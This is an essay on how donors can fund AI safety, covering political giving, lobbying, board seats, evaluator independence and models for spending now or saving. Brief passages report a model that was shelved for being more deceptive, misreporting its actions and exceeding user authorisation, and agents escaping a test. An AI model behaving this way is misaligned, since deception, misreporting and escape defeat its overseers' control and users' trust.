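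The election could also turn AI safety into a cause of one party. Nearly all of the safety movement's winners were Democrats, and even the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought the party might win would leave it four votes short of 60. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to help override his veto. Public First tried to support both parties. Leicht would go further and create separate groups to speak to different political camps, so that a Republican who cares about national security doesn't have to work with organisations close to the Democrats.

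Political gifts can also harm the donor. Anyone can look up who gave to a federal campaign, and Neyman thought the Trump administration was probably holding gifts to Democrats against applicants for at least some jobs. He calculated that a technical researcher should give Bores $7,000 unless the gift had more than about a 2% chance of preventing a government career. He put that chance at 0.3% or less for a typical technical researcher. For people in AI policy, the threshold was 1% and the chance was much higher, so he called the decision close. He advised against small gifts of around $250 for most people in the field who had not recently given to Democrats, because these gifts leave the same public record and do very little good.

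Some readers thought this was too cautious. JD Vance once called Donald Trump "America's Hitler" in private and still became his vice-president. But Vance had years to make himself useful to Trump, while a recruiter can reject a junior applicant after a quick search, before the applicant gets any such chance. People who hope to work in government can avoid the problem by leaving campaign donations to others.

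### What experienced staff can do

A donation may get someone a meeting, but they still need to know what to ask for. Legislators need useful information as well as electoral support, and they give their limited time mostly to people who can offer one or the other, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*. An experienced lobbyist knows things that donors rarely do, such as which aide is drafting a clause, which change would win over a doubtful senator, and when a proposal has no chance.

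The value of such people was clearest in the summer of 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On a Monday, Senator Marsha Blackburn said she had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the proposal's main supporter. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how she abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours later and the proposal collapsed. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First existed yet. Opponents had to rely on the contacts and alliances they already had, because nobody could have raised money and built new ones in a day.

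Leicht thinks a new political organisation needs a track record, senior staff whom people in Washington already trust, and tested messages before it can spend large sums well. These all take time, so he advises future donors to say now what they want to support, which would let organisers start before the money arrives.

The electoral calendar makes staff even more important on short timelines. The next congressional election is in November 2028, and its winners take office in January 2029. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, no campaign donation made today can change who sits in Congress before then. People who want federal laws by that date will have to persuade the president and the members who take office in January 2027. Money spent on the 2028 presidential primaries could still affect what candidates promise, but they would not yet have the power to carry out those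 promises.

Experienced staff will have plenty to do in the new Congress, where someone has to suggest the right questions for hearings, recognise evasive answers and turn the findings into a bill. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents from early 2027, and House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours.

Money can buy some of this expertise faster than it can buy research talent. More than a quarter of federal lobbyists already work on AI, mostly for companies, and a safety group could hire some of them within weeks. The group would have to check them for conflicts of interest and teach them about AI risks, but they would bring relationships built over years. In Britain, a lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good contacts in the relevant departments had looked for AI safety jobs for six to twelve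 months and seen only one or two suitable ones.

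## Access, trust and independence

A donor can hire an experienced lobbyist within weeks, but some kinds of influence come only with a position or with other people's trust. A safety team can hold back a new model because the company's leaders allow the team to do so. An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. An official can order a company to hand over documents because the law gives that power to whoever holds the job.

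Donors can pay to prepare people for these positions, but they usually can't buy the positions themselves. In the United States it is a crime, with a few exceptions, for anyone outside the government to supplement an executive-branch official's salary for official work. Donors can more easily use money to gain company board seats and shares, and those worried about AI have tried both.

### A board seat at OpenAI

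Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, when OpenAI was a non-profit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and much less from the research the money paid for.

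Open Philanthropy reasoned that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, perhaps within 20 years. In that case, a leading developer would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more research on AI safety and future policy problems.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that OpenAI might instead be influencing Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the money still meant little to OpenAI, he argued, then what OpenAI gained was the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously.

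Karnofsky held his seat on OpenAI's board for about four and a half years. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber) lists him as one of eight directors in 2020. Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, a competitor, and Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September.

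Before leaving OpenAI, the future founders of Anthropic unsuccessfully asked its board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a New York Times report quoted in Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was still a director at the time.

The board removed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later accused him of repeated dishonesty and said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer when Altman was removed, testified that he had once falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

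The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay without him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Even Murati wanted him to remain. She thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner resigned, and the new directors hired a law firm to review the events. They said the firm had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

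Elon Musk, whose early funding was crucial to OpenAI, didn't keep his influence either. Altman testified that Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued to make OpenAI a non-profit again, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

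Defenders of the 2017 grant say that OpenAI would have existed without it. One of them, who went back over messages from the time, thought OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. On this view, the grant delayed that change somewhat, and Karnofsky used his board seat to make the other leaders spend time on safety and governance. Critics answer that the grant helped a company that sped up AI development, and that Open Philanthropy made little effort to keep the seat.

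The defenders are probably right that the money did not decide whether OpenAI survived, since its original backers had offered up to $1 billion and the grant added only $30 million. Hoffman's point about endorsement is harder to dismiss, because many people concerned about AI risk had to decide in those years whether to work at OpenAI. But nobody has shown how many of them the grant persuaded, or what Karnofsky's presence on the board changed. The board seat gave Open Philanthropy little influence. It carried one vote in eight, the payments behind it were due to end in 2020, and Karnofsky's tenure ended because of a conflict that Open Philanthropy already knew about.

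### Investing in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both were already major funders of AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Neither the investments nor the board seat gave control of the company. Anthropic set up a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose a majority of the directors. The trust should stop investors from putting profit before safety, but it also limits what investors who care about safety can demand.

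The founders said in 2022 that Anthropic should build models close to the best available so that it could study their dangers, but should not race ahead of other companies. In February 2026 the company dropped what many people had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks became too great. It reasoned that stopping alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led this revision, according to Transformer. As an employee, he had far more direct influence over the company's safety policy than its early investors had as shareholders.

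Supporters of the investment can point to Anthropic's effect on its rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said he would let outside evaluators check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Critics reply that the investors helped add another competitor to the race, and that Anthropic joined it by choice.

By both sides' accounts, Anthropic's founders steer the company. The investors' main decision was therefore which founders to back, and they had to make it in 2021. A new donor can't make that decision with Anthropic now. At the listing price, $30 million would buy about 0.002% of the company.

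### The power of insiders

Employees can sometimes stop actions that shareholders can't. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at finishing complex tasks, so OpenAI was holding back a more capable product.

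This decision was easier than some future ones will be. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to do what its safety team wanted. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's standard is particularly high for models it releases to users. But a model kept for internal use can still speed up AI research, or escape from a test as OpenAI's agents did in July.

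OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that it shelved the model. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR's team into its offices for six days for the investigation, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* describes.

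OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

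The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

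Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three shared or with whom. A serious leak would justify dismissal at almost any company. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's other employees have learned that a company can suddenly take away access and influence that took years to build, and they may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. A better test is whether OpenAI writes clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which the letter also requested.

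OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, lost two heads between July 2024 and spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company then put a committee in charge and planned to rotate the committee's leadership every year. Rotation may bring in fresh views, but each new leader has to build authority again.

Employees have the most power when they act together. The staff who brought Altman back in 2023 made up more than 90% of the company. In 2026 Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Wang guessed that the signatories were about 8–10% of the staff of the leading AI companies. A company could keep working if that share of its staff left, though it would struggle if they included most of its safety researchers.

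Donors can make it easier for employees to speak up, for example by paying for legal advice or offering jobs to people who are dismissed. But an outside job can't replace the access a dismissed researcher loses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside its models. Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but finds them far weaker than that promise.

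Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

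The other agreements are narrower. METR will examine one very large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

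Larger donations wouldn't have won these groups better terms. A donor can pay for a seventh person on Apollo's team, but that person would face the same restrictions. Reputation has helped more. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more private information and more editorial independence earlier in 2026 than evaluators had previously received. An evaluator needs companies to trust it with their secrets and the public to trust it to publish bad news. Taking money from the companies would damage the public's trust.

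### When money makes evidence less useful

An invented example shows how much a conflict of interest can weaken an evaluation. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. An independent evaluator would detect the danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. An evaluator afraid of losing a company's money might report the danger only 20% of the time. If that evaluator says it found nothing, the chance is still about 26%.

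Suppose readers can't tell which kind of evaluator wrote a report and think each kind equally likely. A clean report then leaves their estimate at about 18%, so even an honest evaluator's report loses almost half its effect.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to much of it. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, so some of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future tests and to offer all companies equal access.

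Organisations have responded to such conflicts in very different ways:

| Organisation | Public position on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none from the companies or from staff of the leading ones, but uses free access to models |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Accepts none from leading developers, and currently none from their staff |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from AI companies, and lists donations of $70,000 or more |
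| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Had no published policy on donations from staff in March 2026 |

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and together provided less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept any donation made or directed by AI company employees. This excludes many of the richest people who care about its work, but METR has still raised plenty of money.

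No rule removes every conflict of interest. METR still uses large amounts of free computing power that the companies it evaluates provide and could withdraw. Investors can also gain as much from a favourable report as employees can, and METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million payment from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This disclosure lets readers see that Epoch depends heavily on one philanthropic funder, but not whether this affects which questions it studies.

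### Donors who work for AI companies

The founders and staff of Anthropic have promised to give away well over $100 billion, and some of it will go to groups that scrutinise Anthropic. Critics fear that these donors will favour work their employer likes, such as model testing and technical research, over campaigns to stop or slow AI development. This could happen without anyone giving an instruction, because thousands of colleagues who share friends, information and a financial interest in one company may make similar choices.

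Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. This is a reasonable strategy if companies would reject anything more demanding, but it is also what a shareholder in such a company might prefer. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have turned the group down because it doubted the campaign would work, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim.

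Some critics argue that safety funding can do harm. In their view, thousands of well-paid researchers working with AI companies would reassure legislators that someone has the problem under control, while the companies continued to build more dangerous systems. The researchers might also stop criticising an industry that pays for their work.

This harm is more serious if researchers can't make AI safe as fast as companies are developing it, because research that makes people feel safer could then delay laws that are needed. If researchers can keep up, cutting their work would be a serious mistake. The harm is also more likely from some projects than others. An audit that gives a company a good grade on a narrow test can mislead the public, whereas METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on a company's cooperation but made OpenAI look worse.

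The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, but that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's employees using their money to improve their own industry. He said they are experts in it and deal with it every day. They may know which safety methods a company could adopt next month, or which public claims an evaluator should check.

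By March 2026 Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Alex Bores and three other politicians who favour AI safety laws, so their political donations don't suggest that they oppose regulation. But Anthropic itself supports some regulation, so we can't tell from these donations whether its employees would fund a campaign for a law that seriously hurt the company.

One critic has suggested a test of this fear. If it is justified, within five years Anthropic's wealth should provide more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than the rest. But slow growth could have other causes, such as poor results. If transformative AI arrives soon, the answer may come too late to be useful.

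### Possible safeguards

A pooled fund, which combines money from many donors and lets someone else choose the grants, can partly separate an employee who donates from the evaluator that receives the money. METR already accepts money from several such funds. This separation works only if donors can't influence the choices and the fund doesn't depend on the same donors for next year's money. A fund run by the donors' friends and former colleagues may make the same decisions the donors would have made.

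Donors can reduce this dependence by giving several years' money at once, with no right to take it back. The fund should also sell any AI shares quickly. If it held $1 billion of Anthropic shares and one of its grantees published a finding that lowered the share price by 10%, the fund would lose $100 million as a result of good work it had paid for.

An independent board can protect a fund or an evaluator if its members have no stake in an AI company and control the budget. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but relied on staff who were willing to leave with him. An evaluator's board needs staff who will stay and publish an unwelcome report, and enough reserves to pay them if a funder leaves.

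Contracts can protect individual findings. An evaluator can insist on terms that let it choose its own questions and publish negative results, and that let the company remove only real secrets. Apollo obtained some of these terms from OpenAI. An evaluator with money from elsewhere can more easily refuse poor terms, which is a good reason for independent donors to support it.

METR doesn't accept donations from Anthropic employees, but an employee can still help it indirectly by funding work that doesn't involve judging AI companies, such as protection against pandemics. Donors with no ties to the industry would then have more money left for evaluators like METR. The employee can't arrange a swap with another donor, because METR's rule also covers donations that someone else makes at an employee's direction.

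## Spending now or saving for later

Independent donors who want to support groups like METR also have to decide when to give. Workers don't have the same choice, because a researcher who does nothing useful in 2027 can't do two years of work in 2028. A donor who keeps $1 million in 2027 will probably have a little more to give a year later. Donors can also borrow money to give more now, as MacAskill points out in *When should an effective altruist donate*. He noted that even Good Ventures, which was trying to spend its money quickly, was still saving most of it.

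People can save their labour for later only by training others or by earning money and hiring someone. Training others takes months or years, and Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, notes that hiring may work badly if suitable people are hard to find. On short timelines, donors can still choose to wait, but workers mostly have to decide what to do now.

### A model with two dates

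Suppose a donor can give at only two dates, now and once later. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before, so that four times the money does twice as much good. If the donor spends a share x of the money now and saves the rest, the total good is:

√x + (1 − p)√(kR(1 − x))

- p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before the later date and makes the savings useless.
- R is what each saved dollar grows to, so a 10% return gives an R of 1.1.
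- k is how much more a dollar buys at the later date. If the price of what the donor wants to buy halves, k is 2.

The donor should shift money between the two dates until one more dollar would do equal good at either. This happens when 1/√x = (1 − p)√(kR)/√(1 − x), which rearranges to:

x = 1/(1 + (1 − p)²kR)

With a 10% return, the donor should spend these shares now:

| Chance that AI arrives first | A later dollar buys the same (k = 1) | A later dollar buys ten times as much (k = 10) |
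|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% |

In deciding whether to save, how much a dollar will buy later matters more than the chance that transformative AI arrives before the donor spends it. Even a donor who sees a 50% chance of AI arriving first should save almost three-quarters of the money if it will buy ten times as much later.

A k of 10 is plausible for some purchases but not others. Routine AI labour may get that much cheaper within about a year, but an experienced lobbyist won't, and a donor can't buy election advertising after the election. Donors should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of spending. They might reasonably pay for staff and political work now while saving to buy AI labour later.

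The formula doesn't suit small donors, whose gifts don't use up the best opportunities. Each dollar they give does about as much good as the last, so they should give everything either now or later. Saving is better only if (1 − p)kR is greater than 1. With a 20% chance that AI arrives first (p = 0.2), a 10% return (R = 1.1) and k = 1, the product is 0.88, so a small donor should give everything now.

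The model also leaves out several things that affect large donors. Savings may still do some good after AI arrives. If they would do half as much good then as now, the donor in the lower left of the table should spend 62% now instead of 78%. Grants made now can raise k by helping organisations grow so they can use more money, while new donors can lower it by funding the best projects first. The model also treats p as fixed, although some political work aims to delay dangerous AI.

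### Models with more dates

Dickens modelled all AI safety donors as one funder who decides once a decade how much to spend on research. In the model, humanity survives if the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

With a median AGI date of 2050, taken from surveys of AI researchers, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% of the money a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hadn't arrived.

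These rates are surprisingly low for a funder who expects AGI within ten years. One reason is that, in the model, any money left over after AGI arrives safely still has value. In an earlier version, the funder sought only to minimise the chance of extinction and spent far more each decade, sometimes everything at once. One reader, William Kiely, preferred that version, arguing that safe AGI would be worth so much that leftover money would hardly matter. Dickens kept the later version because it was a harder test. It gave the funder a reason to save, and shorter timelines still led to faster spending.

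Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In practice, a grant made in 2026 may pay for research done in 2028, so a funder facing the same risks should start spending earlier than his model implies.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model, again with a single funder. It works in four steps:

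1. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over how companies and governments develop AI. The rest earns a return.
2. The spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget adds 15% more influence. Influence also fades, losing half its value in about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it.
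3. The two stocks combine into "preparedness". The formula is the same constant-elasticity function that earlier combined money and people.
4. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

A computer then searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success, given the funder's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The results below give average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the funder's money.

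| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

About half the spending goes to research and half to influence in every case. Timelines matter most in the bottom row, where success is unlikely. If AGI is far off, a funder there does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, there isn't enough time to save that much.

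Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at once and looked for a plan that worked reasonably well across the whole range. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when everyone knows it is coming and the funder can spend some of its savings on last-minute work. The model's measure of success increased by 36% with a six-month alarm in which the funder spent 10% of its money, and by 56% with a year-long alarm in which it spent 20%.

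The prospect of an alarm raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, although we might expect the prospect to favour saving. This is probably because Cook and Corlouer expected last-minute money to buy very little research. Doubling the emergency budget produced only about 4% more research, while doubling the research done before the alarm made the emergency work 23% more productive. They thought the useful work might be possible only inside secure company sites, where a few highly skilled people would do it and outsiders would be unwelcome.

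### Which inputs have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer took their main forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, whose median date for AGI in October 2022 was 2040. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and someone who agrees with them should spend at least as fast as in the 2030 column. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for a broader milestone, and someone who trusts that forecast might still use the last column.

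In the model, about $4 billion is available for AI safety. That estimate was 15% of a total that included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and FTX collapsed within weeks. Anthropic's owners alone have since promised roughly $360 billion to all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would have $36 billion, nine times as much as in the model.

Faster spending is better when funders have more money, because they can reach the steep part of the curve sooner. But spending 30% of $36 billion in a year would mean giving away almost $11 billion, around ten times what Coefficient Giving plans to commit in 2026. The model doesn't account for grantmakers' limited time. It includes diminishing returns but keeps them the same every year, whereas a real field can become much better at using money as its organisations grow.

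The other two changes favour saving. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder's money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. The value of the Anthropic founders' pledges rose almost eightfold between January and early December 2026. A repeat is unlikely, but a funder who expected even a small part of that growth would have good reason to wait. Cheap AI labour could also make last-minute research far more productive than Cook and Corlouer assumed. They suggested that users of their model who expect this should enter higher returns for the fire-alarm period.

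Cook said he had thought about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The more useful result is that a funder who expects AGI soon should usually spend its money much faster than it grows.

A funder can plan its spending without knowing precisely when transformative AI will arrive. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and then became convinced of the earlier one could do about 40% better by changing its plan. The opposite correction gained about 20%. Changing confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

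Spending too slowly seems to be the worse mistake, but that depends on how hard AI safety is. In Cook's hardest case, the largest losses came from being confident that AGI would arrive soon and being wrong, because a funder who does this uses up its money while success is still out of reach.

### Which date to plan for

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Mia Taylor argued that donors and workers should plan for different dates. They define "leverage" as the good someone could expect to do if AI research became fully automated at a particular time. For work to prevent AI from taking control from people, leverage is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

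They estimated that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027. A later date gives governments more time to prepare and makes it less likely that a tiny group could use AI to seize power. They thought that if automation came much later than 2035, China would have more influence, which would raise the risk of extreme concentration of power again.

Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think people who are ready for direct work can probably achieve that larger reduction but donors probably can't, so they suggest that donors plan for dates nearer 2035.

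The estimates of the future's value are very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill made theirs separately, and MacAskill's were between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, although both favoured 2035. They said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put 2027 first.

A donor also has to weigh leverage against probability, which the note sets aside. Suppose a donor's grants would reduce the risk equally in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, and the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 one. A donor who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should still plan for 2027, because 2 × 1 is more than 1 × 1.4.

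Cook and Corlouer's results are some reason for caution about Forethought's advice to donors. In their model, a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save for the chance that it comes late. Saving is best when success is very unlikely in the near term, more preparation brings steep gains within a few decades, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. The third condition looks doubtful now that AI companies and their critics each spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.

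The strongest objection to the claim that donors can do little on short timelines is that they could pay for AI systems to do the research. Forethought expected AI workers to make very large sums easier to spend, but mainly on longer timelines, which might include a long period when AI could do human-level research and remain under control. Since then, AI agents have outperformed experienced researchers on safety problems where results can be clearly scored, and funders can already pay for this work.

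Buying AI labor on a large scale still takes people. If researchers earned METR's salaries and used AI at OpenAI's median rate, $100 million a year would support about 105 of them and their agents. Spending $1 billion a year would take more than 1,000 researchers, roughly the lowest estimate of how many people now work on existential risk from AI. Donors could spend more per person on automated audits, but not enough to use tens of billions of dollars in a year.

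Forethought's advice therefore still holds for the largest sums but is too pessimistic about smaller ones. Over the next year, a donor with $50 million could probably find a team that has a good way to measure safety and buy it a lot of useful AI labour, but a donor with $20 billion couldn't spend most of it that way in 2027.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill has since made a bolder case for waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Davidson discuss whether donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress that could follow once AI does its own research. Investments might have grown 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers would also remove the hiring problem, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find extraordinary bargains. They could pay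 for AIs to speed up work on pandemic defences, computer security, how AI models work, and neglected subjects such as population ethics.

MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, thinks the figure should be closer to 30–50%. Counting from August 2026, when she wrote, his estimate works out to about 1.5% of the current budget per year and hers to 9–15%.

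Disagreement about investment returns alone could produce a gap this wide. In the two-date model, suppose that a later dollar buys as much as one today and that there is a 50% chance AI makes savings useless. The donor should then spend 29% now if investments grow tenfold, but 4% if they grow a hundredfold.

Carol N's main objection to saving for later is that other donors also own AI investments, though she doesn't dispute that they could do very well. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other people plan to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the total.

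Her $100 billion is a high estimate, because it is the top of the range in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the global development think tank CGD, and covers all causes. If only $5 billion a year of new money were going to AI safety before the tenfold growth, the donor's $10 billion would be about a sixth of the total, which is still a large fall from a half. In the two-date model, if other people's growing wealth entirely cancels out the donor's returns, kR is 1, and the donor should spend 80% now at even odds of AI arriving first.

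She also argues that giving now makes later giving more effective. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors learn from the results of their early grants. MacAskill accepts much of this, and thinks spending that prepares donors to give more later will often be the best option. His main doubt about waiting is that philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that AI can't speed up. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already prepare donors in this way, so they should count as preparatory spending.

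Some opportunities have fixed dates. A donor who kept 95% of their money until 2030 would have little to spend on the 2028 presidential election, which could decide who governs the United States during an intelligence explosion. Other projects take a long time however much funding they get. One commenter, Denkenberger, gave the example of testing how crops grow in nuclear-winter conditions.

Another objection to waiting is that it assumes the hardest problem, aligning AI, will already be solved. MacAskill suggested that a donor might let an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people want, run their foundation. But Carol N points out that if people don't yet know how to align AI, giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve the problem comes close to letting it take over. Zvi Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that by the time AI could do this work, people will either have lost already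 or be winning with plenty of money, and the best opportunities will be gone.

The dispute is partly about what the money is for. Carol N thinks MacAskill cares less about preventing extinction than about which possible future humanity gets if it survives. A donor with that priority may learn a lot by waiting until the possible futures are easier to foresee. A donor who mainly wants to prevent disaster should spend much sooner, because money saved for an intelligence explosion may come too late to prevent it.

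Saving for years also gives donors time to change their minds about giving. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through on the Giving Pledge looked underwhelming more than a decade after it began. MacAskill suggests that donors guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with binding rules. A donor-advised fund protects them only partly, because the money can stay there for years.

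### Giving before other donors do

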